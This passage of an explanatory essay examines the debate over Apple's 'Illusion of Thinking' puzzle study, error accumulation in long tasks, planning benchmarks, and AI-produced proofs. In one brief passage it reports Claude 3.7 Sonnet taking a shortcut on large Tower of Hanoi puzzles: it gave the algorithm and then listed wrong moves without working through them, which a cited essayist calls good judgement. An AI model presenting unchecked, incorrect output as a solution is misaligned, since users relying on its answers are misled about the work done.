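Lawsen objected that some Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Apple's team accepted this point and removed all results above 12 disks.

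But the models failed much earlier, at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that a model must write out the whole list again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen argued that they choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". The revised Apple paper replies that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution. A choice to stop early would not explain why a model made an illegal move before stopping.

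In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, where it also used fewer tokens per request. The study was small, with one model and ten trials per size, but its results make it unlikely that answer length is the only cause of the failures.

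When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled with four or more disks. They often made legal moves back and forth, and they kept using many tokens as they failed. The decline in tokens therefore depends partly on how researchers set up the task.

Another possibility is that small random errors add up over a long answer. Apple's team reran R1 with random sampling turned off, so that it always chose the most probable next token, and the collapse came slightly earlier. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most probable token can also be wrong.

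The River Crossing objection is the most damaging. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple's team tested such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen says that models received zero for correctly recognising that the task was impossible, but doesn't say how often this happened. It may have been rare, since o1-preview identified only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible in the o1 study.

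The revised paper drops the cases with six or more pairs. It indirectly concedes the mistake by saying that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at that size because the boat must then hold four. Apple's researchers maintain that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

That defence holds for the models they tested, but not for reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, and reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, so a puzzle with 100 pairs needs 197 crossings but hardly any search. There is no such simple routine with three seats.

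This also supports Lawsen's objection that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a short rule determines every move, however many disks there are. In Blocks World, the solver has more options at each step, and finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

The revised Apple paper largely agrees. It reports that models solved some Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves more than half the time, but failed on River Crossing puzzles that need about 10. It suggests that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, and says that its measure is mainly for comparing sizes of the same puzzle. Even with that restriction, the Tower of Hanoi result is informative. Adding disks doesn't make the rule harder, so a collapse as disks are added suggests trouble applying it many times in a row.

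Lawsen also noted that the Blocks World prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Models may have used their tokens on a harder problem than the one Apple's team graded. The revised paper drops "minimum" from the prompt, but its main text still describes the goal as finding the minimum number of moves.

The last dispute is about tools, because Apple's team didn't let models write and run programs. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but acknowledges running too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare the ban to a maths exam in which students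 must integrate by hand.

Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so reproducing one is weak evidence of problem-solving. But a person who understood the puzzle would also rather state the rule than list 32,767 moves. Apple's test measures whether a model can carry out a long procedure without help, and a model could fail it despite knowing the procedure.

### Planning since the Apple paper

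Newer language models can plan, contrary to the conclusion of earlier research. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These tasks were far harder than PlanBench's main test, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The language models used no tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved with meaningful names and with random ones.

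| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the valid plans were hundreds of steps long, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. Random names still lowered scores, but much less for the strongest model. DeepSeek-R1, which Apple also tested, fell from 19 of 45 Blocksworld tasks solved to 3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 34 to 31.

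Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the obfuscated domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks across them when the names were random. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that remembering domains doesn't fully explain its ability.

They also list some limits. The classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. The test accepted any valid plan, and classical planners remain well ahead when the plan must be the shortest possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead also did not extend to every domain. In one about planetary rovers, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

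These results make failure on large problems weaker evidence that a model cannot reason. Scorpion Maidu, a planner that follows general rules by design, still failed on 126 of the 360 tasks. But such a planner fails by running out of time or memory, while a language model can return a plan that breaks the task's rules.

Recent models have had mixed results on Mystery Blocksworld. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of the problems unaided, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. When GPT-5.4 translated the problems into PDDL and passed them to a classical planner, the success rate rose to 100%. This fits Kambhampati's advice to combine models with reliable external programs, but the same method barely helped Gemini-3-flash. The exact figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues, because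 another language model judged the plans by comparing them with a reference answer.

La Malfa and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, on one of Apple's puzzles, Tower of Hanoi, at increasing sizes. It solved 73% of the problems unaided and 91% with a planner. The researchers say this contradicts Apple's paper, which they describe as reporting results only for Claude models. Apple's paper also covers models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. The unaided result shows that a newer, small model can solve many of these puzzles. But it is an average over several sizes, so it doesn't show whether accuracy still collapses once there are enough disks.

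## Why models fail on long problems: Faith and Fate and Apple's execution tests

A model may fail on a large puzzle because it lacks a general method or because it makes mistakes in carrying one out, and the final answer can look the same either way. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by examining a model's intermediate steps and controlling the examples they trained it on. Apple's researchers later ran simpler tests of the same kind on reasoning models.

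### Computation graphs and the three tasks

The first of the team's three tasks is multiplication. One of their examples is 7 × 49, and a simple computation graph for it starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the final digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The longest path runs from the digits through 63, the carry and 34 to the answer, so this graph has a depth of four. Longer numbers make the graph deeper. They also make it wider, because the solver must track more values at once.

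The second task is a logic grid. The solver works out who lives in which house, and what car or pet they have, from clues such as "Arnold is in the third house". The algorithm fills in at least one cell of the grid at each step, starting with cells that need the fewest clues.

The third task is to pick non-neighbouring numbers with the highest total. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5, which gives 8. Dynamic programming, the standard method, works backwards from the end of the list. At each number, it compares the best totals with and without that number and keeps the higher one. This gives running totals of 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and a second pass uses them to choose the numbers.

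In early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to near zero as the problems grew. These figures are now out of date, but in June 2025 Lawrence Chan's essay about Apple's puzzle paper, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, still listed ten-digit multiplication among the things language models could not do.

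### Training on every small problem

To test whether the models failed for lack of practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further (fine-tuned it) on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. The questions went up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new questions of these sizes but failed on larger ones.

The team also trained GPT-3 on worked solutions that spelled out every multiplication and carry, with the same result. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without worked solutions, didn't help with larger problems either.

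This is some of the best evidence that GPT-3 had not learned a general procedure. Someone who has learned long multiplication makes more slips on longer numbers, but doesn't go from nearly perfect to almost always wrong when one number gains a digit. The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because they learn partly by trying problems and getting rewarded for correct answers, while GPT-3 only learned to predict the text of the examples.

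Another possible cause was the way GPT-3 splits numbers into chunks of several digits. To check this, the team trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, with one token per digit on numbers of up to four digits. It still did badly, failing even on three-digit problems, which were within its training range. The model may therefore have been too weak to show whether the chunking was a cause.

### Did the models match familiar calculations?

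Dziri and colleagues tested directly for pattern matching by comparing GPT-3's written steps with its fine-tuning data. For each value the model wrote down, they counted how often the full set of calculations leading to it appeared in that data. In the example above, the calculations behind 34 are 7 × 9 = 63, the carry of 6, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34. In both multiplication and the number-picking task, the sets of calculations behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often in training than those behind wrong answers.

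Pattern matching predicts this result, but the result is a correlation. Calculations that are common in training may also be easier in other ways, and a model that followed rules imperfectly might do better on those too. The team could not examine GPT-3's internal computations to see what its answers were based on.

Two other findings support this. Models often got the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. And when GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the worked solutions it was trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working. In those cases, the written steps can't fully explain how the model reached the answer.

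Apple's researchers could not run such a test because they could not see the training data of Claude, DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini. They inferred from the models' failures that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. Chan disputes this for the three-pair puzzle, whose solutions are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia.

Chan did find some support for Apple's view. Models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used a traditional name for it, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of Apple's actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the reasoning before it had failed, which suggests that the model remembered the solution. GPT-3 similarly gave correct answers to multiplication problems despite errors in its working.

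### How small errors add up

Even a model that knows the right method will fail on long problems if it makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it gets each step wrong with probability e, the errors are independent, and it can't recover from one. Its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for the Tower of Hanoi with an error rate of 1%.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
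|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Accuracy falls from fairly good to almost zero within a few disks because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The model is no worse at any single move, and its ability doesn't break down at a particular size.

The formula fits DeepSeek-R1's results on this puzzle quite well. R1 solved 18.2% of Apple's eight-disk puzzles, which implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles. Apple's team found no successes at nine disks, a result that a sample of 25 attempts would produce more than 40% of the time.

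Dziri and colleagues proved two more general versions of this argument. The first covers n separate calculations that the model then combines, such as multiplying a long number by each digit of another and adding the results. It assumes that errors are independent, that the model combines the results perfectly, and that different intermediate results rarely lead to the same answer.

The second covers a single step repeated n times, with each result feeding into the next. It assumes that after a mistake, each step has at most a probability c of returning to the right value. As n grows, the probability of failure approaches a limit of at least 1 − c/(c + e). The paper informally states that the probability of failure "decreases" exponentially with n, but its formulas show that success becomes less likely.

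The assumption about recovery matters most for reasoning models. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than e because a model would recover only by luck, but a model that checks its work can recover more often. If e is 1% and c is 4%, the formula allows a success rate of up to 80%, however long the task is.

### Apple's tests of execution

Shojaee and colleagues gave models algorithms for solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping puzzles. They expected this to help, because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before.

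This is good evidence that finding a method was not the main problem in the Tower of Hanoi. Chan's explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm, so the prompt added nothing new, and the hard part was applying it hundreds of times by hand. *Faith and Fate* had already found that training GPT-3 on worked examples did not help it with larger problems. Apple extended this finding to reasoning models, although it only put the method in the prompt.

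Apple's researchers added the Checker Jumping test to answer the objection that models might have memorised the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. This test is weaker because the method they supplied was a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and undoes those that lead nowhere. A model following it still has to search for a solution, so the test doesn't separate finding a solution from carrying one out.

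In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate can't easily explain this. If the model got 1% of moves wrong, its first error should come around move 100 on average in any long puzzle. If Apple's figures are averages over 25 answers, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

When Chan reran the puzzle with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often took a shortcut. It wrote that the task would need too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working through them. This could explain both the early errors and the drop in thinking tokens on large puzzles. Chan considers the shortcut good judgement, since a long manual solution was likely to contain mistakes.

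But Chan's explanation is incomplete. The model took the shortcut with both ten and twelve disks, so the shortcut alone doesn't explain why the errors came earlier with twelve. The shortcut also can't explain River Crossing with three pairs, where Claude's first error came around move 4 of an 11-move solution. For the first error to come that early, a constant error rate would have to be about 25% per move, compared with about 1% for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The error rate therefore depends on the kind of step as well as on the model.

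R1's accuracy still collapsed without random sampling, and in Blocks World it collapsed on much smaller puzzles. R1 solved 44.1% of four-block puzzles with sampling, but its accuracy collapsed at that size without it. The error formula could still apply, because it covers independent errors from any source.

**Solutions inside the chain of thought.** Apple's team also extracted every complete list of moves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought and checked each one with a simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which the team calls "overthinking". On medium-sized puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one later. On the largest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong answer.

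The way the team counted solutions may exaggerate the overthinking. If Claude wrote out the same list of moves more than once, only the first copy counted. A model that repeated a correct answer while checking it would get no credit for the later copies, but any new wrong list would still count against it. This doesn't affect the finding for the largest puzzles, because there were no correct solutions to repeat.

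### Longer tasks since Apple's paper

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that Apple's researchers mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. In their view, models that follow the right plan for many moves must know the plan. This is a reasonable reading of the Tower of Hanoi results, but not of River Crossing, where models made their first error almost immediately.

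To test execution alone, the researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't have to plan or recall anything from training. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

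The error rate also rose as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. This was partly because the text grew longer. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues changed the number of errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not.

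Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single answer. When asked to add up the numbers for a long list of words, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-R1 passed 100, while DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, failed after a handful when it had to answer directly. But a model can add numbers in any order, which makes this task more forgiving than Tower of Hanoi, where each move depends on the one before.

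The same formula that predicts collapse also predicts rapid gains as accuracy per step rises. A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing 693. That improvement would barely show on a test of short questions, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that corrects errors as they occur. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, the system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

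The model produced one move per call, given a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system requested each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong.

Voting is very effective when errors are independent. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With an error rate of one in 1,000, a model that answered once per move would almost certainly make a mistake within a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes on each move raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 99.9%.

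Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move barely changed as they added disks. This suggests that a larger puzzle does not make the rule harder to apply, and that much of the difficulty in Apple's test came from producing the whole solution in one answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the puzzle into short requests and still saw failures at around eight disks, but they asked for several moves at a time and did not use voting.

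The million-move solution shows that a model can apply a rule correctly in a very large number of positions, few of which it is likely to have seen in training. It is not evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can plan, because people chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, and an ordinary program counted the votes.

### "Fundamental barriers" and the proofs of 2026

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", a much stronger claim than that certain models fail on certain puzzles. They hedge it with "may" and acknowledge that the puzzles represent only a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

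Chan places the paper in a tradition of arguments about the limits of neural networks that goes back to the 1960s. Critics in this tradition often acknowledge that the networks do impressive things, then show that the networks fail on a toy problem and conclude that their apparent ability is an illusion. Chan objects that this treats reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People also rely on rules of thumb that work in some situations and fail in others. Chan would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves, and would write a program instead.

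According to Chan, a convincing case for a fundamental limit would need strong evidence from real tasks or a mathematical proof that applies to them. It would also have to explain what models already do well and why further research won't remove the limit. Apple's paper does little of this. *Faith and Fate* does contain mathematical proofs, but they show only that errors add up if they are frequent enough and the model can't correct them. Better models and voting can change both conditions.

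The strong claim now also conflicts with what AI systems have done. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their AI models' refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture in computer science that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Refuting it doesn't show that P equals NP, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced, and AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, according to *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026). Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*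 (October 2026).

Apple's researchers defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. A refutation that nobody had found in 27 years is a novel goal, and the models could not have retrieved it from their training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models face a fundamental barrier to reasoning in Apple's sense.

This doesn't overturn Apple's measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which were much weaker models. A proof doesn't show that a system is reliable, because one success can follow many failed attempts. Lean also rejects invalid steps, so a model can repair them, while the models in Apple's test had to produce a long answer without feedback.

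The new proofs may combine familiar techniques in an unfamiliar way, as a defender of the pattern-matching hypothesis could argue, but mathematicians often work that way too. If matching and recombining patterns can settle a problem that experts could not, then showing that a model relies on patterns is no longer evidence that it can't reason.
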